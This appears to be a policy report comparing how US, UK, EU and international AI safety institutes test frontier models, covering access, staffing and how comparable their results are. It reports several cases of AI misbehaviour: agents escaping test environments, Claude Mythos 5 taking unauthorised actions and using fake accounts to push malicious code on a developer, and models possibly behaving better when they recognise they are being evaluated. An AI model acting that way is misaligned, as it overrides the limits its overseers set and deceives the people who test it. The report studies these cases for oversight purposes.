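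The testers had Kimi K3 try a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a test using 41 real flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, it never got full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers called the results preliminary, and they had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from one benchmark.

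The Kimi K3 evaluation is the best public evidence that the center could work fast. Two institutes in different countries agreed on a result within a week, after the June order and during turmoil at the center. The test needed only automated tasks and an existing simulated network, so it does not show that the institutes could have done expert grading as quickly.

Both known exceptions concern Chinese models. Officials may have meant the halt only for American models, or may have allowed exceptions for foreign ones case by case. Either policy harms the center's credibility, even if every number it publishes is correct. Readers who see only the weaknesses of Chinese models can't tell whether the center found similar weaknesses in American models and didn't publish them.

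By November the center had stopped publishing altogether, according to the Associated Press. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the details of the arrangement are uncertain.

### The Super Intelligence Force

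On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a few days after meeting the heads of large AI companies, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and an order of 29 September told agencies to use it. The force has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
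- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office

Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its announced job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

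The announced job is to coordinate relations with people outside government, but a testing network needs somebody to decide which agency tests a model first, who may see the results and what to tell the developer when two agencies disagree. Clayton could still take on these internal disputes, since he has the president's backing and oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. But he would then be judging disputes in which one side partly answers to him.

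None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the center, or from the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear laboratories. Ferguson also has a conflict because the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. A company under investigation may hesitate to tell the force about a new problem. Kupor's place on the force could be useful, however, because the personnel office has some control over how agencies hire and pay technical staff.

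### The case for the security agencies

Supporters of the new arrangement make the serious argument that much of what attackers can already do is classified. VandeHei goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency with enough technical skill and staff to red-team the leading models.

That claim is too strong. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and its public work on DeepSeek and Kimi was sound. The claim is more convincing if limited to judging how much harm a new capability could do to important systems.

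Encryption is the best example. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Private talks had begun in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and the NSA issued a public warning and instructions for companies.

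The NSA makes and breaks codes, so it can judge such a discovery better than a small office of AI testers. It can also work on the details in secret, which matters when a foreign government might steal the work. NIST, a civilian agency, also had something to offer because it writes the encryption standards that much of the world uses. The case therefore supports involving the NSA, but it doesn't show that the NSA should be in charge.

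White House backing also brings influence that the center lacked. Before 2026, when the center found a dangerous capability, it could only tell the developer and hope for a response. A developer is much more likely to act after a call from the White House, as Anthropic did in June. Some people quoted by the Associated Press expected that a closer link to the president would give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

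But this weight comes from the president's office, not from the quality of the tests, so the government can make a developer obey without convincing anyone of its findings. The public doesn't know what evidence led to the directive to Anthropic, or whether officials would have sent it to a company on better terms with the White House. In September the administration also used its influence to put American testing ahead of UK AISI's.

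### What the critics object to

The Federation of American Scientists mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. The American radiation detector office had a similar problem when it tested machines that it wanted to buy. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, according to the Daily Signal, so it too may have to judge models that it wants to use.

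Critics of the center's new reporting line worry that officials will alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anybody has changed a result. But because the center no longer publishes, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the agencies' resources and proper roles are unclear for technical work such as developing the tests. Treasury, for instance, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse on software flaws that the order told it to set up. That may be because departments normally prepare their budget requests well before June.

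Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on 13 October. They asked the administration to give the center enough money and expertise to keep up with new models, and to make sure that the center and the national laboratories could test independently, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the framework for AI regulation that Cantwell had published six days earlier, which also gave the federal government a role in testing.

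The senators and the administration agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both want to involve the security agencies and share the work among several bodies. They differ mainly over whether the civilian center should be strong enough to run tests on its own.

### Was the network to blame?

We can separate the causes by asking whether each problem would have occurred if the United States had put all its testers in one institute.

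Officials could have dismissed a director within days just as easily if the country had had a single testing institute, and they could have ordered it to stop publishing just as easily too. Both were political decisions by people with power over the center. But the network may have reduced what the White House stood to lose by halting publication, because the NSA could go on testing while the center kept quiet. With a single institute, officials who wanted to silence the testers would have had to think harder about losing their cooperation.

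The center's small budget is also mostly a political choice. Congress and the administration could have given a network's lead agency $80 million, roughly what the British institute gets. But the structure probably made the shortage easier to ignore, since everyone could assume a richer member would pay for the next task. CFIUS had the same weakness when its caseload grew much faster than its members' staff.

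The secrecy came partly from choosing the NSA as lead agency. The NSA keeps its methods secret by habit and often for good reason, so a network it leads will publish less than one led by a standards agency. But the White House could have published the framework's rules without revealing any test questions.

The concentration of power in the NSA's director is almost the opposite of a problem caused by using a network. A network makes it easy to separate the jobs, for example by having NIST check the tests that the NSA then uses. Both agencies were available, but the order did not divide the work between them this way.

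The overlapping roles are the clearest harm from splitting the work among agencies. The center and the agencies named in the order can test the same model for the same risk, and a developer has two official routes into government. A single institute might have internal rivalries, but its director could quickly decide who talks to which company. A better-drafted order could have prevented this problem in the network too.

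The split by subject is harder to fix with a better order. Suppose a new model nears the danger threshold in both hacking and biology, and could help someone attack a laboratory's computers and then use what they stole. The NSA would assess the model's hacking ability in secret, while the center would arrange biology tests with TRAINS members, some of whom might not have permission to see the NSA's results. No named official has to combine the two findings before the 30 days run out.

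## Do single dedicated institutes do better?

No American official is required to combine one agency's findings on hacking with another's on biology. In Britain, the cyber and biology testers both work for UK AISI, so its directors can compare their results without asking another agency. That makes UK AISI the natural comparison for the American, Japanese and French networks. But Britain also gave it looser hiring rules and more money than most governments spend on testing, so nobody can credit its record to structure alone. The European Commission's AI Office is also a single body and has legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but it has published little testing.

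### Its own testers, with outside help

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it recruits for its own teams. Its jobs page lists openings under cyber and autonomous systems, chemical and biological risks, red teaming, alignment and human influence. Most tests therefore don't have to wait for another agency to lend staff.

In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. Roughly half of that was an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay, which let the ministry pay engineers more without raising salaries for everyone else. At the time, the institute had £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The £1.5 billion overstates what the testers can use, because universities and companies share the machines.

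According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of this will go to testing.

UK AISI still depends on partners for expertise it can't hire. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, knows how real attackers work. The defence laboratory Dstl helps assess military and weapons risks, and the Home Office and UK AISI share a team that studies criminal misuse. These partnerships work much like a network, but if a partner is slow to reply, UK AISI can still run most of its tests and publish the results under its own name. J-AISI couldn't do the same because it could not yet test models itself.

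AI companies are becoming partners as well. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory could help testers check whether a model's advice on pathogens works in practice. But UK AISI would be in an awkward position if it came to rely on resources from two companies whose models it tests.

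### What the 2026 tests found

The most alarming result came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 tests by UK AISI, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests*. That is 21%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. This was probably the incident that led UK AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests in August.

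Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training would be good news, but if the newer models had only recognised that they were being evaluated, they might behave worse in ordinary use. UK AISI wants access to Anthropic's next model, so its willingness to disagree with the company publicly is some evidence of independence, though weak evidence because the two agreed on the main finding.

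UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also produced worrying results. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, succeeded in all 12 of its attacks on a simulated company network. OpenAI released both models, but before launch it may have responded to the results by strengthening the cyber safeguards, which the testers had switched off for the network attacks. Outsiders can't check, because neither UK AISI nor OpenAI has published a list of what changed between the test and the release.

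Between May and August 2025, OpenAI and UK AISI tested and improved the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without any guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models that monitor for misuse. This is nearly everything UK AISI had asked for in its 2024 advice on access. The work also lasted months, which suits safeguard testing because testers find a hole, the developer closes it, and the testers try again. A 30-day window allows far fewer rounds.

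Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the ministry's annual report, write that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. That count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed.

In another 2026 study, which needed no developer's permission, UK AISI compared the hacking ability of two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of closed models. The Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate roughly how long it has to prepare between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and the day anyone can download a model that has it. The US center's estimate of eight months for the DeepSeek model covered mathematics and science as well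 as hacking, so the two results don't conflict. The study also depended on continuity at the institute, which had kept comparable results for earlier models.

### From the testers to the prime minister

The British government has responded more visibly to UK AISI's general warnings than to any single test. De Zoete and Burnikell warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter of 29 November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they called this highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

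The next day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also asked UK AISI to publish the letter. He must already have been concerned, because he had spoken to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. Still, two directors could give the prime minister and the public their judgement within days. The head of a 17-member network would probably have had to clear such a letter with at least some members.

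This closeness to power could hurt the institute's independence. UK AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. If its tests later support the standards it proposed, developers who dislike those standards can easily accuse it of bias.

### When Washington wanted to go first

Britain's dependence on American goodwill was visible before September 2026. In June, when the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

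In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described fears in Britain that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

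On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had also helped stop the US center from publishing its findings in June. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, wrote that a British official confirmed the report on 25 September. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

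*White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports two reasons given by an American official. The developers were American companies, and Washington wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it shared the models with allies. The second reason has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. But a British test could also find holes in a model's safeguards, and fixing them would benefit American users.

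The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of that month, according to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. If the official was right, either officials applied the policy loosely or it allowed the British to test second.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. British access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind resumed after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The interruption is usually given as 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models it lasted longer, at least 32 days from the news about Mythos 5.1 on 9 September.

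UK AISI had good testers, secure facilities and a long relationship with both companies, but none of this protected its access. Another government could interrupt access under the voluntary agreements with a request, though it had no part in them. Because the request had no formal legal basis that outsiders could examine, Britain had nothing to challenge in court and could only lobby. The lobbying worked, partly because Britain is a close ally and the companies respect its tester. A smaller country might have waited much longer.

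The obvious remedy, a British law compelling developers to hand over models, might not have covered Mythos 5.1. Such a law would probably apply to companies that sell their models in Britain, and Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States. It would have helped more with Opus 5.5, which was on general sale, by giving testers a version without the usual refusals, though they might have received it only after the launch. None of the measures the Prime Minister's Office listed on 30 November would give UK AISI a right to see a model. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

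### What Europe's AI Office can demand

The European Union has such a law. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

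The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later, on 2 August 2026. An evaluation would normally go through these steps:

1. The office asks the developer for documents and the results of its own tests.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the office consults the AI Board, which represents the member countries.
3. The Commission requests access to the model, giving its reasons and a deadline. It can ask for source code as well as a connection to the running model.
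4. The office runs the tests, or independent experts do so on its behalf.
5. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or take it off the EU market.

A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Anthropic or OpenAI would face no such fine for refusing UK AISI access.

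These powers have limits that matter for speed. The office has to consult the member countries before an evaluation, though they have no veto. It also has to expect developers to challenge harsh decisions in court, which is a good reason to work slowly and document everything. The law does not require companies to get the office's approval before a launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice under which they give the office a safety report by the time a powerful model reaches the market, but that report contains the company's own evidence, so it can't replace an independent test.

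The EU AI Office is probably limited more by its technical staffing than by the law. Its roughly 140 people also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act, so it pays for outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of technical work in six parts, covering weapons risks, loss of control, cyber attacks, manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing agents. The total is roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget for a single year.

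A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also warn the office about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate one. The panel gives the office access to people it could never employ full time. But most members have other jobs, and a professor who reads test results a few days a month can't build a cyber range. An office that relies on contractors and part-time experts also has to pass work back and forth, much as a network does.

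By early December 2026, four months after its powers began, the AI Office did not appear to have published its own test of a frontier model. Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and the Office may have requested documents or begun an evaluation in private. For now, it has strong rights to see models but little public evidence that it can test them. UK AISI has weaker access rights but more public evidence of its ability to test models.

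### Two single bodies with different records

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2023 | 2024 |
| Early funding | £100 million | Less than half of that |
| Staff | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) | About 140 (2026) |
| Hiring | Nearly any nationality for many technical jobs | EU citizens |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | By legal demand, since August 2026 |
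| Own tests of named frontier models | Published regularly | None known |

The AI Office's limited testing record suggests that concentration alone isn't enough to produce good testing. But comparing the AI Office with UK AISI is also inconclusive, because its main job is to enforce a law and UK AISI's is research.

The same problem affects comparisons between UK AISI and the networks. UK AISI had about eight times as many staff in August 2025 as J-AISI had in March 2026. If 36% of J-AISI's 30 staff had been technical, as at UK AISI, it would have had about 11 technical people, too few to match the output of UK AISI's 90 under any structure.

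Comparing UK AISI and J-AISI at a similar size is more revealing. In May 2024, six months after it opened, UK AISI had just over 30 technical researchers and published tests of five unnamed language models. J-AISI had about 30 staff two years after opening and could not yet run its own evaluations. But the UK figure counted only researchers, while the Japanese figure included part-timers and administrators. UK AISI also started with more money, and its ministers asked for tests from the beginning, whereas Japan's first asked for studies of methods and standards.

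Political backing may explain both the structure and the results. A prime minister who cares about frontier AI is more likely to create a dedicated institute, and also to fund it, relax the hiring rules and call the heads of AI companies. Britain might have done nearly as well by giving the same support to a lead agency with a few strong partners. It also has Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, which helps with recruitment and access.

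To separate the effect of structure from all this, a fair comparison would hold several things constant:

- Both testers get the same version of the model on the same day, with the same safeguards switched off.
- They have similar numbers of technical staff and the same computing budget for each model.
- They have the same legal powers and a similar relationship with the developer.
- They have existed for about the same time and have the same job.

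It would then count the days until each tester gave the developer a usable finding, and check how many known dangerous capabilities each one missed. No two institutes come close to meeting these conditions. Changes within one country are more practical evidence. For instance, if Britain gave UK AISI a legal right to access models and changed nothing else, any improvement in its access would be due mainly to the law.

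Whether an institute employs a core team of testers may matter more than whether it works within a network. The US center leads a network and has had only about $10 million a year, yet it completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Like UK AISI, it has its own testers, whereas J-AISI and INESIA started mostly as coordinators and left technical work to their members. This is a plausible guess rather than a finding, because the evidence comes from a handful of countries that differ in many other ways.

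Single management seems to have helped UK AISI respond quickly to the August incident. Within two months, it had paused and reworked its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most of them. In a network, several agency heads might have had to agree on what was safe, and the laboratory that owned the computers might have disagreed with the agency that designed the tests.

But the pause also took out most of Britain's public capacity for such tests at once. A second competent tester could have kept some of this work going, provided it didn't share the faulty setup. Relying on one institute also concentrates the strain on staff. Koopman reported in September that several UK AISI staff had been off work with stress, during a period when new models arrived every few weeks. The institute has also had to replace senior people, including its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. In September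 the government named Jade Leung as UK AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her second role could give the testers more influence in government, but it also leaves her less time for the institute.

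## Can several institutes produce one reliable test result?

During the 2026 pause in UK AISI's riskiest cyber tests, another institute could have stood in only if its results were comparable to UK AISI's. This is hard to achieve because two competent teams can give the same model the same questions and get different scores.

Safety institutes got different results the first time they tested a model together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9%, the British at 94.8% and the Americans at 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three teams had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step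 by step. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The British team used basic instructions and scored 73.3. The American team, which spent longer improving its prompts and had the model reason before answering, scored 82.7. Both scores are valid, but a government that wants to know the most a model can do needs the higher one.

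### Where the differences come from

| Source | How it can change a score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Clearer instructions bring out more of the model's ability |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes the model's choice of words more random |
| Tools | An agent that lacks a tool may fail, or need many more steps |
| Token limit | A model fails if it uses up its allowance of text before it finishes |
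| Hosting | The company running the model may use a compressed copy or allow less input |
| Translation | One changed word can make a harmful request harmless |
| Grader | People and automated graders may disagree about what counts as a pass |

Testers can easily overlook how hosting affects results. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely next word, but its answers can still vary because the host processes many customers' requests in batches. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the international network's guidance, also warns that two hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises testers to try a few questions first and compare the results with published scores.

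### Telling noise from a difference in setup

Suppose two sites give the same model the same 1,000 questions. The model gets 900 right at site A and 870 at site B. To find out whether the gap is just luck, an analyst has to compare the answers question by question:

| | Right at site B | Wrong at site B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at site A | 860 | 40 |
| Wrong at site A | 10 | 90 |

The results differ on 50 questions, and 40 of those favour site A. If the two setups were equivalent, each of the 50 would be as likely to favour B as A. Fifty coin tosses split 40–10 or more unevenly only about once in 40,000 tries, so the setups almost certainly differ.

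But suppose the results differed on 230 questions, with 130 favouring A and 100 favouring B. The overall scores would still be 900 and 870, yet chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty. The analyst should then ask for more runs before looking for a cause.

To find the cause, each site can first repeat its own test to see how much the score varies when nothing changes. Site B can then run site A's code. If the score rises to about 900, the cause was probably in B's code, such as its prompt or token limit. If it stays near 870, hosting is the more likely cause. The sites should also read the 40 answers that were wrong only at site B. If most break off just before the final number, the token limit was too low.

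Sites that publish only overall scores can make a rougher check. The British and American GSM8K scores differed by 1.6 points, with margins of ±0.6 and ±0.5 points. If these margins are standard errors (the typical size of a chance error), the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points. The difference is twice that, which is borderline evidence of a real discrepancy. Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, far too large a difference to be due to chance.

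### Safeguards in ten languages

The network published two larger exercises in 2025. Every member except the United States took part in both. Like the 2024 pilot, they were studies of method, and no release decision or launch deadline depended on them.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | United States, UK, Singapore |
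| Languages, February 2025; full report in June | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Five kinds of harm, ten languages | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

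Singapore, Japan and the UK led the language exercise, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and each institute then graded the answers in one to three languages. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether hosting affected the results.

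*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. These figures come from a single run per language.

A language model also graded every answer and disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Most often, they disagreed because the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

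A low rate of disagreement can hide a serious problem. On one set of 800 Japanese answers, the automated grader and the human graders disagreed about acceptability only 7% of the time. But the automated grader passed more than half (59) of the 111 answers that the human graders judged unacceptable. The true share could be higher, because the human graders could see the automated grades and may have followed some of them. In the next exercise, Singapore kept the automated grades out of the main grading sheets.

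Native speakers also caught errors in the questions. In the Malay version of one prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting had become one to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, noticed that T. S. Eliot's poems were out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt about copying "The Waste Land" didn't test whether a model would help someone break the law. A single central team would probably have missed some of these problems.

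### Agents that look safe because they fail

The third exercise tested agents, and its first part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore led this part and ran the main tests, while other institutes graded the results and translated the tasks and simulated tools. The languages now included Hindi but no longer included Cantonese or Malay. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation.

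An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, or completed a harmless one without doing damage. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller. Depending on the language, one automated grader disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. For example, if an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders failed it for partly complying, but an automated grader sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished the task.

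The Farsi results show why local graders need to look beyond the pass rate. On tasks about leaks, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that examined the transcripts found little sign of better judgement. The agents were often worse at using the tools in Farsi, so they left harmful tasks half done. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

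Translation errors also caused some of the failures. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent could not find that person. So the low pass rates reflect broken tests as well as weak safeguards.

### Hacking tests at three sites

UK AISI led the second part, which used 40 tasks from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier ones from another, Intercode. The British, EU and Australian teams first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text), to make sure their setups matched. Each team then changed some settings, one at a time. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

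Most changes had little effect on the success rate. Doubling the token limit hardly helped, and the uncertainty in the scores stopped shrinking after about five attempts. Agents that lost a programming tool usually found a workaround, though one used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode as before, an increase that the score alone would not show. The models were fairly weak, solving only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks or fewer, so a higher token limit might matter more for a frontier model.

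Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. Signs of them appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

A shared protocol removes accidental differences between sites, but every site also repeats any mistake in it, so they can all get the same wrong score.

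### Two environments for the same tasks

Singapore and South Korea tried a different approach in a later exercise, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* first described in January 2026. The two institutes agreed on 12 everyday office and customer service tasks and on how to grade them. Each then built its own test environment to see whether the setup changed the findings. In South Korea's environment, for instance, the agent questioned a simulated user only if it chose to, while Singapore's software made the two take turns.

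*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely. The institutes also improved the grading by replacing broad judgements with 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per task, such as whether the agent had put a password-like access key in an email. If an agent never sent the email, graders marked the question "not applicable" instead of giving a pass, and the institutes counted how often this happened. An agent could no longer look safe merely because it had failed early, as some had in Farsi.

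This is a good way to check a surprising result, because a quirk of one environment is unlikely to appear in the other. But it takes roughly twice the engineering work, so a network could not do it for every model.

### One analyst of record

The 2025 agent report contradicts itself about how temperature affects hacking performance. In its detailed results, Model E gets worse as the temperature rises and Model F is largely unaffected, but its list of lessons reverses the two models. The larger model's overall English pass rate on the fraud and leak tasks also differs between chapters, at 57.1% in the Farsi chapter and 60% in the French one, perhaps because one team left out tasks that graders had been unable to classify.

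These slips do little harm in a study of methods, but in a report to a minister about an unreleased model, they could lead someone to fix the wrong thing. A joint test therefore needs one named team, the analyst of record, to hold all the logs, recalculate every number and answer for the final result. Singapore came close to this role in the language tests, since it ran the models and gave every institute the same grading guide and score calculator. The analyst doesn't have to overrule local graders, but must record where they disagree and make sure each figure means the same thing throughout.

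Taking part in a joint test doesn't prove that an institute could run one alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three network exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from grading answers in the second exercise to writing tasks in the third, but no record shows that it ran a model in either. The network's ten members are therefore not interchangeable as testers. If Singapore had withdrawn from the language tests, another member would have had to take over the technical work before anyone had answers to grade.

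### What the members agreed on

In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to a new focus on the science of measurement.

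The meeting led to a short paper in February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should:

- Decide what they want to learn before they test.
- Publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work.
- Choose settings that suit the purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
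- Check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- State the uncertainty and make tests realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Any of these would be hard to object to. The members left open several questions more likely to divide a network: what to test first when time and money are short, which details to keep secret, and how closely reports should follow a common template. They also had not settled whether each test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or how to test a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it. NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and said the US center would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

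The network's best-practice document, completed in July 2026, is more specific. It tells evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but lets them adapt the prompts to each model if they want to see its best performance. They should refine those prompts on questions that don't count towards the reported results, or they may tune the prompts to the test. They should also keep full logs that include the model version, host and settings. Such logs would have made Singapore's low maths score in 2024 quicker to explain.

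After the network met in Seoul that month, the AI Security Institute reported that members had also published their own answers to some of the open questions. France's INESIA advised evaluators with few resources to first ask which results would change a decision, then start with quick tests. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but would withhold dangerous details, such as test data on biological weapons.

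The common guidance covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out agent testing, red teaming, expert assessment and human uplift studies, as well as how to interpret the results. A government would rely on these harder methods to judge a dangerous model. Institutes that share such a test still have to agree on most of the procedure themselves. The members planned to work on agents next.

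## Which designs let a network test quickly and with authority?

National institutes spent months agreeing on how to run their joint tests. The delay did no harm because no launch depended on the results. Agencies that share an unreleased model for 30 days have to settle most questions before it arrives. Ten design choices could help, though each has drawbacks and most of the evidence for them comes from other fields.

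### Who decides, and how fast

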